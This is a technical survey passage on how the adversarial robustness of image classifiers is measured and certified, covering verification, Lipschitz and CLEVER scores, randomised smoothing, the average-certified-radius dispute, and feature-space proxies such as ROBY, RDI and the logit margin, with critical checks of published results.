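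Scionis and colleagues' pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it can't fairly test such defences. Attacks like Square Attack could be added, but queries would then have to be counted differently. FAB's failure showed up in AttackBench because the pool also included APGD. If the pool had contained only FAB and DeepFool, the frontier for that network would have been much too high, and both attacks could have scored well.

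## Can the distance to the decision boundary be guaranteed rather than estimated?

Attacks give only an upper bound, d(x), on the adversarial distance r(x). To guarantee that an image is safe, we need a proof that covers every permitted change at once. Such a proof yields a certified radius, c(x), below which no change alters the prediction. If we set c(x) to zero for misclassified images, then

c(x) ≤ r(x) ≤ d(x).

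At any budget ε, the share of images with c(x) > ε is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, which complements the upper bound from attacks.

Suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.02 and the best attack finds an error at 0.05. The image is safe at a budget of 0.01 and vulnerable at 0.06, but we don't know whether it is safe at 8/255 (about 0.031). Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a large gap may mean that a stronger attack exists but hasn't been found. A loose proof would leave the same gap, so we can't tell from its size alone whether to improve the attack or the proof.

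### Exact verification

A complete verifier takes an image and a budget ε and, given enough time, returns either an adversarial example within ε or a proof that none exists. In the common ReLU design, each unit of the network passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with zero. Once we know which units are positive, the network is linear and the problem is easy. But if 20 units could be positive or negative within the budget, there are about a million combinations. Verifiers calculate bounds that rule out many combinations at once, and split up only the cases that remain.

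Each verifier query tests one budget, so finding a distance requires a search. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues search for each image's critical ε, the largest ℓ∞ budget at which the network is provably still correct. They test budgets two at a time from a grid of 400 between 0.001 and 0.799. A proof at the larger budget also covers the smaller one, and an adversarial example at the smaller budget also counts at the larger one, so one result often makes the other query unnecessary. For an image with r(x) = 0.05, queries at about 0.27 and 0.53 would both return adversarial examples, and the next pair would be near 0.09 and 0.18. Each round leaves about a third of the range, so six rounds locate r(x) to within 0.002.

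Each query could use one processor core for up to an hour. About 2% of cases timed out or reached the memory limit, which makes the interval wider, but its lower end is still valid.

The resulting distributions show that robustness curves can cross even when proofs replace attacks. Two of the three MNIST networks in the study had these robust accuracies:

| Network | ε = 0.012 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
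| mnist-net | 94.8% | 40.4% |
| mnist_relu_4_1024 | 93.9% | 71.9% |

With about 1,000 images, the 0.9-point lead at 0.012 is small enough to be noise, but the 31.5-point difference at 0.04 is far too large.

Bosman and colleagues also found that, within a network, the distributions of critical ε differed significantly between digits, so an average over all images can hide a class that is easy to attack. The images that were easy to perturb also varied between networks, particularly among the 6s, where those that were easy for one network were often not easy for another. They also measured how far each 9 was from being mistaken for each of the other digits, and most of these distributions differed too. These differences matter when some errors are worse than others, such as misreading a 130 km/h sign as a stop sign rather than as a 120 km/h sign.

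Network size is still the main obstacle. In 2018, Weng and colleagues considered exact methods plausible only for very small networks. Bosman and colleagues have since made a clear advance by verifying networks whose names suggest layers of up to 1,024 units, but the computation required limited their study to three MNIST classifiers. The ImageNet models on public leaderboards are far larger, so a guarantee for them usually has to come from a looser bound that takes less computation.

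### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

If we know how fast the margin can fall, we can work out how far an attacker must go to bring it to zero. Let g(x) be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of one rival. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much g can change over a given distance:

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖.

In the worst case, the margin falls at rate L all the way, so g(x + δ) is at least g(x) − L‖δ‖. This stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

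g(x) / L,

which is therefore a safe radius. With several rival classes, we compute one radius for each and keep the smallest.

For a smooth function, the Lipschitz constant L is the largest dual norm of its gradient, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector w everywhere, so the bound equals the exact distance. Weng and colleagues extended the proof to ReLU networks, which have no gradient at the points where a unit switches on or off.

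On a curved boundary, the certified radius can be smaller than the true distance, as in the two-value example used for the FAB attack. The margin there was 1 − u − v², and the original input (0, 0.5) had a margin of 0.75 and a true ℓ2 distance of 0.442 to the boundary. The margin's gradient has length √(1 + 4v²), which over all valid inputs is largest at v = 1, where it equals √5 ≈ 2.24. The certified radius is therefore 0.75/2.24 ≈ 0.335.

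A smaller search region gives a smaller constant. If we consider only points within R of the input, v is at most 0.5 + R, and the best choice of R gives a certified radius of 0.373. Shrinking the region further doesn't help, because the constant limits the gradient only inside the region, so the certified radius can't exceed R. At R = 0.1, for example, the gradient's length is at most 1.56, and 0.75/1.56 is 0.48, which is more than the true distance, but the certified radius is only 0.1.

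Finding a deep network's largest gradient is hard, even in a small region. Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer's Lipschitz constant separately and multiplied the results, which gives a valid but very loose bound. Suppose one layer doubles its first coordinate and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The certified radius is then four times too small, and with five such pairs in a row it is 1,024 times too small.

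### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues proposed estimating the constant instead. Their score, CLEVER, samples gradients around an image and uses extreme-value statistics, which describe the largest values in random samples. For each rival class, the procedure is:

1. Draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a distance R of the image.
2. Compute the dual norm of the margin's gradient at every point, and keep the largest value in each batch.
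3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This distribution has an upper end-point, which serves as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

CLEVER computes 512,000 gradients per image and rival class. Even that many samples may miss the steepest point, so CLEVER fits a distribution to the observed maxima and uses its end-point instead of the largest gradient observed. The fitted distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly all images. But the test only checks the fit to the observed maxima, so it doesn't confirm that the end-point, which may be larger than any of them, is accurate.

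If the estimate of L is too small, the score is too large and may exceed r(x). An attack can expose some of these mistakes by finding a misclassified input closer to x than the score. Weng and colleagues found such cases for at most 4% of images on two ImageNet networks. On a third, Inception-v3, the ℓ2 score exceeded the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. They note that the excess was fairly small, but any excess means that the score is not a guaranteed lower bound on r(x).

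Siedel and colleagues ran the same check on their three CIFAR-10 networks, using the distances from their combined attacks. In ℓ2, the share of scores that were provably wrong was:

| Network | 5 batches of 5 points | 500 batches of 1,024 points | Run time of the larger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3% | 15.3% | 18.6 hours |
| Noise-trained | 36.4% | 17.5% | 32.5 hours |
| Adversarially trained | not measured | 13.9% | 31.3 hours |

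The run times are for 500 images. The true error rates may be higher than these percentages, because a score can be smaller than the attack's distance and still exceed r(x).

Under ℓ∞, 54% of the noise-trained network's scores were wrong, and the average score (0.0128) was larger than the average attack distance (0.0102). Siedel and colleagues suspect that training on random noise made the network smooth at the kind of random points that CLEVER samples, but left steeper directions that an attack could find. Under ℓ1, the standard network's scores were too low instead. Many were zero, and the average was 0.18, compared with an average attack distance of 3.66.

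*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the CLEVER score can fail completely. Rounding the inputs of any vulnerable network to 255 levels hardly changes its predictions, but it makes every sampled gradient zero, because the rounding function is flat except at its jumps. CLEVER then gives the network the highest possible score, as it would for a constant function.

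A staircase has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER arguably was never meant for it. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which gives the network a Lipschitz constant, though an enormous one. If the ramps take up a trillionth of the range, 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 image would hit one about 0.0016 times on average, so CLEVER still reports the maximum even though the true bound is close to zero. Goodfellow adds that rounding inside a computer can flatten gradients in the same way without warning the user.

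Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network works and can therefore compute gradients as if the staircase weren't there. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients, reduction to 3-bit colour depth and JPEG compression. With the most likely wrong class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with compression, so neither transformation inflated the score.

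The reply deals with masking that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already acknowledged that such a user could remove the staircase. It doesn't help with unnoticed masking, and it can't explain the errors on the noise-trained network, which had no staircase.

The same paper derives a bound that also takes curvature into account. If b is the length of the gradient at the original input and a is the largest curvature nearby, the margin can't reach zero within

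(−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x))) / a.

In the two-value example, b = √2 and a = 2, which gives 0.411. This is closer to the true 0.442 than the 0.373 from the gradient alone. On a real network, however, the value of a also has to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee is lost again. In tests on a CIFAR-10 network, neither version of the score was consistently larger than the other.

### Randomised smoothing

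Randomised smoothing replaces the network with a classifier that is easier to analyse. To classify an image, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common class. If that class has probability p among the noisy copies, the certified ℓ2 radius is

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

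The formula comes from the worst case, in which the original network's boundary is flat. If a flat boundary lies at distance d from the image, the noisy image stays on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for d gives the radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no other shape of boundary with the same p lets an attacker succeed with a smaller perturbation.

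The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. Even if the smoothed classifier has a radius of 0.64 around an image, the original network may have an error at a distance of 0.001. If the misclassified region is small enough, the noise rarely lands in it, so p hardly changes.

In practice p is unknown, so evaluators count predictions on N noisy copies and use a value that p exceeds with high confidence, usually 99.9%. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the radius in the example drops from 0.64 to about 0.56. If 90,000 of 100,000 agree, it drops only to 0.63. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong.

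Sampling also limits how large a certified radius can be. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) points out that even if all of the usual 100,000 copies agree, the radius is only about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, every certified curve therefore reaches zero by about 0.95, however robust the classifier is.

This formula requires p to be above one half because it assigns all the remaining probability to one other class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) contrasts it with a version that uses the runner-up's own probability, q, and gives a radius of σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and q = 0.10, the first formula gives no certified radius and the second gives 0.29, before any allowance for sampling error.

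More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to classify. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the regions assigned to some classes shrink as the noise level σ grows and eventually vanish, so certified radii rise and then fall. Sun and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on Gaussian noise follow this pattern. As σ increases from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1.0, the average certified radius goes from 0.486 to 0.562 to 0.534, and certified accuracy at radius zero falls from 81.3% to 68.7% to 51.5%.

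### The dispute over average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often summarise a classifier by its average certified radius (ACR), counting misclassified images as zero. The ACR is the area under the certified curve, and a few very robust images can dominate it, just as they can dominate the mean distance. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the ACR.

One of their arguments concerns a classifier that gives every image the same label. Noise never changes its prediction, so its radius on the images it gets right depends only on N and σ, and grows without limit as N increases. They compare it with a useful classifier that has p = 0.9 on every image, for two equally common classes and σ = 1:

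| Noisy copies, N | ACR, same label for every image | ACR, p = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice although neither classifier does. Above 200 copies, the useless one always leads.

A second problem is that the radius rises very steeply as p approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to an image's radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. A developer can therefore raise the ACR more effectively by working on images that are already easy.

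Sun and colleagues tested this by deliberately favoring easy images during training. They discarded hard images, sampled easy ones more often, and searched for noise that would still fool the network on the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this produced an ACR of 0.760, slightly above the best earlier method's 0.757. The table compares the method's certified accuracy at several radii with that of ordinary training on Gaussian noise.

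| Training | ACR | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The second network is worse at small radii and much better at large ones. Sun and colleagues accept that the gains at large radii are real progress, but object that ACR hides the losses at small radii. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that introduced new models or training and claimed the best results to date, seven based that claim on ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius.

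They propose two replacements. If N and the confidence level are fixed, researchers can report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. For Gaussian training, that would be 81.3% at radius 0, 50.0% at 0.5 and 23.8% at 1.0. These figures describe a training method rather than a single classifier, because the first two come from a network with σ = 0.25 and the last from one with σ = 1.0. If N varies, researchers can report the distribution of p across images, measured with a large N. A model that has more images above every value of p from 0.5 to 1 is better for any N. If two models' distributions cross, neither model is better overall, as with robustness curves that cross.

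### The GREAT Score

All of these methods assess a classifier on a fixed set of test images. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho instead estimate an average over the distribution that the images come from, using a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into new images. For each generated image, they take the classifier's output for the correct class, subtract the largest other output, and multiply by √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. Negative values count as zero. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.88. The GREAT Score is the average over the generated images, and they present it as a certified lower bound on the mean ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary.

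The claim assumes that the generator reproduces the real distribution, that its images belong to the requested classes, and that the outputs lie between 0 and 1. Its proof also appears to have a gap. The factor of √(π/2) comes from a smoothing result that limits how fast an average over Gaussian noise can change when the noise is shifted. Here the Gaussian noise is the generator's input, but the proof applies the limit to changes in the finished image, which has no noise added to it.

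The linear classifier from earlier is a counterexample. It gave an image a score of 0.7, and the image's ℓ2 distance from the boundary was 0.31. That score corresponds to probabilities of 0.67 for the correct class and 0.33 for the other, so the supposed bound is 0.42, which is larger than the actual distance. Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten doesn't move the boundary but raises the bound to 1.25. If a generator produced only images like this one, the average would also be wrong.

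The published results show the same sensitivity. Li and colleagues "calibrate" the score by rescaling the outputs so that the ranking of models matches attack distances as closely as possible. For one CIFAR-10 model, this raised the score from 0.124 to 1.116, although every adversarial distance stayed the same. The averages for all 17 models stayed below those found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, but this observation about these models is not a guarantee.

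The score may still be useful for ranking models. It needs one pass through the classifier per image and ran roughly 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack. Across the 17 models, its rank correlation with RobustBench accuracy was 0.66 before calibration and 0.90 after it (1 would mean the same order). But the correlation depends heavily on the output layer. With an ordinary softmax, it was −0.50 even after the best rescaling, so the more robust models tended to score lower.

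The score uses only a network's outputs, so it can also be applied to online services that keep their networks secret. Li and colleagues tested six services that classify faces by gender, and all six scored lower on generated faces with glasses than on those without. They checked one service with Square Attack, and its accuracy was 65.8% on faces with glasses and 89.0% on faces without.

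## Can distances to class means stand in for distance to the decision boundary?

Attacks and proofs both need many passes through a network for every image. Computing averages of examples and the distances between them takes far less work. For one simple classifier, these averages and distances are enough to calculate the adversarial distance exactly.

### The nearest-mean classifier

A nearest-mean classifier stores the average of each class's training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest average. Suppose x belongs to class a and the classifier gets it right, so x is closer to the mean μa than to any other. The boundary with a rival class b consists of the points equally far from μa and μb. To find how far away it is, take the gap between the squared distances:

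‖x − μb‖² − ‖x − μa‖² = 2(μa − μb)·x + ‖μb‖² − ‖μa‖².

Both squares contain ‖x‖², which cancels and leaves a linear function of x with weight vector 2(μa − μb). The linear distance formula divides such a score by the length of its weight vector, so the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is

(‖x − μb‖² − ‖x − μa‖²) / (2‖μa − μb‖).

The smallest value over all rivals is r(x). For another norm, the dual norm replaces the length in the denominator.

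Suppose the class means are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the input x = (1, 2) belongs to the class at (0, 0). The squared distances from x to the means are 5 and 13, so its distance to the boundary is (13 − 5)/(2 × 4) = 1. The boundary is the vertical line through (2, 0), so the shortest path to it is horizontal. The straight path from x towards the other mean reaches the boundary only after a distance of √13/3 ≈ 1.20, because part of that movement is parallel to the boundary.

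The formula needs squared distances. The difference between the unsquared distances, 3.61 − 2.24 = 1.37, overestimates the distance to the boundary. Half of it, 0.69, is a lower bound, because a step of length s changes each distance by at most s. The rival class with the closest mean may not have the closest boundary. A third class with its mean at (0, 5.8) is 3.93 away from x, farther than the 3.61 to (4, 0), but its boundary with x's class is only 0.9 away.

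### From input space to feature space

Pixel averages are too crude to classify photographs well, so the measures below use averages of a network's features. The formula then gives a distance in feature space, while the attacker changes pixels.

Suppose image P is at a distance of 1 from the boundary in feature space, and image Q is at 0.5. The network magnifies pixel changes by a factor of 100 near P, but only by a factor of 5 near Q. The attacker needs a pixel change of 0.01 for P and 0.1 for Q, so P is more vulnerable even though its feature distance is twice as large. If the network magnified pixel changes equally around every image, feature distances would at least rank the images correctly. A Lipschitz constant turns a feature distance into a lower bound on r(x), though usually a very loose one.

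The error can also go in the other direction, because the nearest boundary point in feature space may not correspond to any valid image.

### ROBY and RDI

Two published measures summarise the feature distances of a whole test set in one number. Let s_k be the average distance from the features of class k to their mean, and d_kl the distance between the means of classes k and l. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, average

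s_k + s_l − d_kl

over all pairs of classes, after rescaling the distances. If we picture each class as a ball of radius s_k, this is the amount by which two balls overlap, so a lower ROBY should mean a more robust network. (One of the printed formulas uses one minus the spread, which would reverse the effect of s_k. The paper's algorithm uses the spread itself.)

Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, compare the same two ingredients as a ratio. Their IntraD is the average of s_k over the classes, and their InterD is the average distance from the class means to the centre of those means. The Robustness Difference Index is

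RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

RDI lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value should mean a more robust network. It groups images by predicted label, so it needs no true labels. For two classes with means at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and an average spread of 0.5 each, RDI is (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and ROBY before rescaling is 0.5 + 0.5 − 4 = −3.

The role of the spread is doubtful even for the nearest-mean classifier, where no network distorts anything. Here are two data sets with the same class means:

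| Class at (0, 0) | Class at (4, 0) | Distances to the boundary | RDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −3), (0, 3) | (4, −3), (4, 3) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | −0.33 |
| (−1.5, 0), (1.5, 0) | (2.5, 0), (5.5, 0) | 3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 | 0.25 |

RDI ranks the data set in which half the points fail at a budget of 0.5 as more robust than the other. The other data set's points are widely spread, but along the boundary, so the spread doesn't bring them closer to it. The mean distance to the boundary is 2 in both cases. Distance to a flat boundary is a linear function of position, so its average over a class equals the distance from the class mean to the boundary, which is half the separation between the class means. As long as every point is on the correct side, the spread can change the shape of the robustness curve but not the area under it.

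The published results look much better than this example would suggest:

| | ROBY | RDI |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | ten per data set | six per image data set, seven on Tiny-ImageNet |
| Image data sets | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | the same, plus CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
| Compared with | success rate of PGD | average success rate of PGD and three other attacks |
| Agreement | Pearson correlation of 0.89 to 0.98 | same order of networks on every data set |
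| Average time | 0.2 seconds, against 16 to 31 for PGD | 4.4 seconds, against 133 for PGD |

Song and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, but the same order also holds for five speech-recognition models. Both measures save time because they need only one pass per image.

ROBY's result was not reproduced in its first outside test. Song and colleagues recomputed ROBY on their own networks, where its rank correlation with attack success should have been strongly positive. Calculated from their table, the correlation was about −0.4 on MNIST, −0.2 on Fashion-MNIST and −0.1 on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to ROBY's rescaling, which is done separately for each network, so scores from two networks aren't on the same scale. Six networks per data set is a small sample, and the attack settings differed, but these limitations should not so easily eliminate a correlation above 0.89. Neither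 paper reports a comparable outside test of RDI.

### Agreement with weak attacks at one budget

RDI ranks the networks in the same order as the attacks that Song and colleagues ran, but some of these attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, their PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the stated budget of 0.1. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beat PGD on all six CIFAR-10 networks and all six MNIST networks. When networks have no defence, such a result usually indicates a problem with the gradient attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no preset budget and should eventually fool an undefended network on nearly every image, but with 50 steps and a fixed penalty weight, it fooled the MNIST ResNet101 on only 43% of images.

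The comparison also covers only one ℓ∞ budget per data set: 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR-10, and 0.01 for the other two. The five CIFAR-10 networks that Risse and colleagues attacked ranked differently at 1/255 and 8/255, so an index that gives each network a single number cannot rank them correctly at both budgets.

Adversarial training is a harder test than comparing undefended designs, because it normally improves robustness a great deal. Chen and colleagues computed ROBY, which should fall as robustness improves, before and after such training. On CIFAR-10, it moved only from 0.4138 to 0.4133 for ResNet50, and it rose from 0.3480 to 0.3567 for MobileNetV2. The ten undefended CIFAR-10 networks range from 0.21 to 0.63. Taken at face value, these scores mean that an undefended ResNet101, at 0.21, is far more robust than an adversarially trained ResNet50. Chen and colleagues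 give no attack success rates for the trained networks, so we can't tell how much added robustness ROBY missed. RDI did better on this test, rising for almost all of the networks that Song and colleagues trained adversarially.

### Changing the network between the samples

Both measures use the network's features only at the sampled images, but the adversarial distance depends on what the network does around them, so a better formula would not solve the underlying problem.

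Take inputs on a line, with three test inputs of one class at 0.8, 1 and 1.2 and three of the other at −0.8, −1 and −1.2. A network with the single feature z = x has class means at 1 and −1 and its boundary at 0. The adversarial distances are 0.8, 1 and 1.2 on each side. Now replace the feature with

z = x + 2 sin(10πx).

The sine is zero at every multiple of 0.1, so all six test inputs keep the same features. The accuracy, class means, ROBY and RDI (0.87) are therefore unchanged. Between the test inputs, however, the feature now swings up and down. A change of 0.016 from x = 1 is enough to reach z = 0, and all six adversarial distances have fallen to between 0.013 and 0.020.

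Attacks can find these errors. The gradient at each test input is steep and points straight at the nearest error, so a single DeepFool step from x = 1 would land within 0.001 of the boundary. But the six features are unchanged, and so is any statistic calculated from them. To conclude anything about r(x) from such a statistic, we also need an assumption about how fast the network varies between samples.

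Trained networks can show the same pattern without a sine wave. Chen and colleagues plotted the features of an undefended ResNet101 on MNIST. The ten digits formed compact, well-separated groups on ordinary images, but these groups broke up when PGD altered the images.

Long training may raise RDI for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues discuss neural collapse, a state that networks approach when training continues after the training error has reached zero. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, and the network's decisions approach the nearest-mean rule. In the limit, IntraD is zero and RDI takes its maximum value of 1, whatever the adversarial distances are. The nearest-mean formula would then be exact in feature space, but it would give all images of a class the same distance to any given rival class.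 Their distances in pixels could still differ.

### The logit margin

Ngnawé and colleagues study an even simpler substitute, the largest logit minus the second largest. They use it to compare images within one network. It doesn't work for comparing networks, because doubling all of a network's logits doubles this difference without moving the decision boundary.

The last layer of most networks is linear, so the linear distance formula gives the exact distance from an image's features to the decision boundary. If the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart, the logit margin is this distance times a constant. The nearest-mean classifier is the special case of a linear layer in which the weight vector of class k is its mean μk and the bias is −‖μk‖²/2.

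They call a network margin-consistent if sorting images by logit margin gives the same order as sorting them by distance to the boundary in input space (the prediction-change distance). This holds exactly when, for every budget ε, some threshold on the logit margin separates the vulnerable images from the rest. If the orders agree, the threshold is the logit margin of the most distant image that is still vulnerable at ε. If they disagree, there is some budget at which no threshold works. For example, suppose two images have distances of 0.02 and 0.05 but logit margins of 3 and 2. At a budget of 0.03, only the image with margin 3 is vulnerable, and any threshold that flags it also flags the other.

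Ngnawé and colleagues tested how closely real networks meet the condition, using 19 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They used FAB to estimate the ℓ∞ distance from each of the 10,000 test images to the decision boundary. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A τ of 0.75 means about seven in eight pairs are in the same order.

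| Networks | Kendall's τ | Robust images flagged when catching 95% of those vulnerable at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, all 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 17 of 19 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, the two exceptions | 0.28 and 0.43 | 83% for both |

For most of these networks, the logit margin therefore gives a useful warning with almost no extra computation, though with a fair number of false alarms. The two exceptions are harder to explain. Both were trained with methods that push the boundary away from the training images, and one has the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19, so high robustness does not mean the logit margin can be trusted.

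The error comes mostly from uneven stretching between pixels and features, rather than from the last layer's geometry. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact feature-space distance, τ rose by at most 0.04, from 0.28 to 0.32 for the worst network. They suspect that margin consistency holds when the network stretches distances by a similar factor around every image, at least at right angles to the boundary. A Lipschitz bound alone doesn't guarantee margin consistency. With a constant of 100, images at distances 0.02 and 0.05 from the boundary can have margins of up to 2 and 5, so their margins could be 1.8 and 1.0, which reverses their order.

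The sine-wave argument also applies to the logit margin, since the margin depends only on the network's output at the image. Relying on the margin therefore requires first checking each network with attacks. For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to take features as input and predict distances, using estimated distances for 5,000 training images. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62, still lower than for the other 17.

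They also propose a shortcut for estimating robust accuracy: attack 500 random images, choose the threshold that fits them best, and apply it to the logit margins of the whole test set. For the 17 consistent CIFAR-10 networks, the estimates were off by 1.0 to 3.1 points, mostly less than 2. Reporting the result on the 500 attacked images directly would give an average sampling error of about 1.7 points, so the gain is smaller than it sounds. For the two exceptions, the shortcut was off by 14.7 and 11.1 points, much worse than plain sampling.

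### Distances between classes and between concepts

Feature distances may predict which wrong label an attack produces better than they predict how large a change the attack needs. In *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) assumed that attacked images end up in neighbouring classes and compared four ways to measure how close two classes are. Linking each image to its nearest neighbours and counting the links needed to get from one class to the other worked better than measuring the distance between class means.

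They used this count to predict the four most likely wrong labels out of the ten classes. The prediction was right for 99.9% and 94.4% of cases on two CIFAR-10 networks, but for only 64.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 55.3% on MNIST. Picking four classes at random would be right around 40% of the time. They tested only one attack, FGSM, arguing that adversarial examples often transfer between models. Their results show FGSM overshooting, with one frog image classified as a deer at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and as a frog again at 0.2.

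*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) measures distance to the decision boundary in a layer of human-readable concepts. A concept bottleneck model converts a photograph of a bird into 312 scores between 0 and 1, for attributes such as beak shape or wing colour, and computes the species from these scores alone. The final step is linear, so the distance to the boundary in concept space has the same closed form as before. Sridhar adds a term to the training loss that rewards large distances and reports that the distance grows from 0.46 to over 4,200 while accuracy stays within 2.2%.

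Those two results belong to different networks. The network with a distance of 4,249 has an accuracy of 61.6%, compared with 72.2% without the extra term. The network that stays close to the original accuracy, at 70.2%, has a distance of 14.3. A distance of 4,249 is also impossible between concept scores, because two lists of 312 numbers between 0 and 1 can be at most √312 ≈ 17.7 apart. If an image were 4,249 away from every boundary, the model would give every photograph the same label, and it could not be right 61.6% of the time on 15 species.

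Sridhar also argues that a larger distance in concept space always requires a larger change in pixels. This is false for the reason P and Q illustrated, although a Lipschitz constant does give a lower bound on the pixel change. If a network passes one input value on unchanged and multiplies another by 100, a concept change of 1 through the first value takes an input change of 1, while a concept change of 2 through the second takes only 0.02. The pixel-space evidence is two example photographs, one attacked with PGD and one with noise, and there is no measurement of robust accuracy.

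### Making the network decide by distance

If distances to class means describe an ordinary network badly, one could change the network to classify by those distances. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the last layer of existing networks with a rule that picks the closest class centre in feature space, and reports higher robust accuracy.

Wang's explanation starts with how much a single score changes relative to its size. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, the features are at about 90 degrees to the weight vectors of most classes, so the logits for those classes are close to zero, and a small change in the features can change them by a large percentage. Distances to most class centres are never close to zero, so the same change in the features alters them by a smaller percentage.

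But a percentage change in one score doesn't determine the label. If the logits are 5 and 0.01, adding 0.1 to the smaller one makes it eleven times as large without changing the prediction. A deeper objection follows from the derivation at the start of this section: picking the closest centre is itself a linear rule in feature space, so an ordinary last layer can draw exactly the same boundaries. Any advantage must come from where the centres lie and how training shapes the features. Wang acknowledges that the effect on the overall prediction is still an open question.

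The plain distance rule gave mixed results. It raised accuracy by 4.6 points on a CIFAR-100 network under one version of APGD, but on the best ImageNet network it lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%. Wang's main method is more elaborate. It mixes long-run class centres with centres calculated from the current batch of images, grouped by the labels that the original last layer predicts, and then picks the closest mixed centre. After brief adversarial fine-tuning, the robust accuracies changed as follows:

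| Data set and ℓ∞ budget | Networks | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4 | 1.6 to 5.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 3 | 0.4 to 1.8 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 4 | 1.5 to 2.7 points |

Whether these gains are real depends on the attacks used to test them. Assigning images to classes is a discrete step, and Wang acknowledges that it masks gradients. In preliminary experiments, a version that used only the batch centres looked robust only because of this masking. For the final evaluation, Wang therefore runs APGD on two substitutes, the original last layer and a smoothed copy of the new one, and tests the resulting images on the real model. Square Attack runs directly on the real model.

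These precautions are sensible but don't rule out masking. Gradient attacks target the original networks directly, while most attacks on the modified networks use images made for a stand-in, which can be less effective after transfer. Wang also left out FAB, cut APGD from 100 steps to 40, and used only 2,500 CIFAR test images, a quarter of the set. That gives a standard error of about one percentage point, so the smallest gains could be noise.

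The batch centres also make adversarial distance harder to measure, because an image's label now depends on the other images in its batch. The same image can therefore have different adversarial distances in different batches. Wang's evaluation does not include an attacker who chooses the other images in the batch.

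## When is a perturbation too large to count as adversarial?

An attacker with a large enough budget can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. A classifier that still answers "3" is then wrong about the image it receives, but it counts as robust because r(x) compares every answer with the original image's true label. A mean distance or an area under the robustness curve that includes such budgets counts these errors as robustness.

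Each input therefore has a largest perturbation size worth testing. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines this limit as ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. ε*(x) has no formula because it depends on how people would label every possible altered image. The distances between examples in a data set provide a rough substitute.

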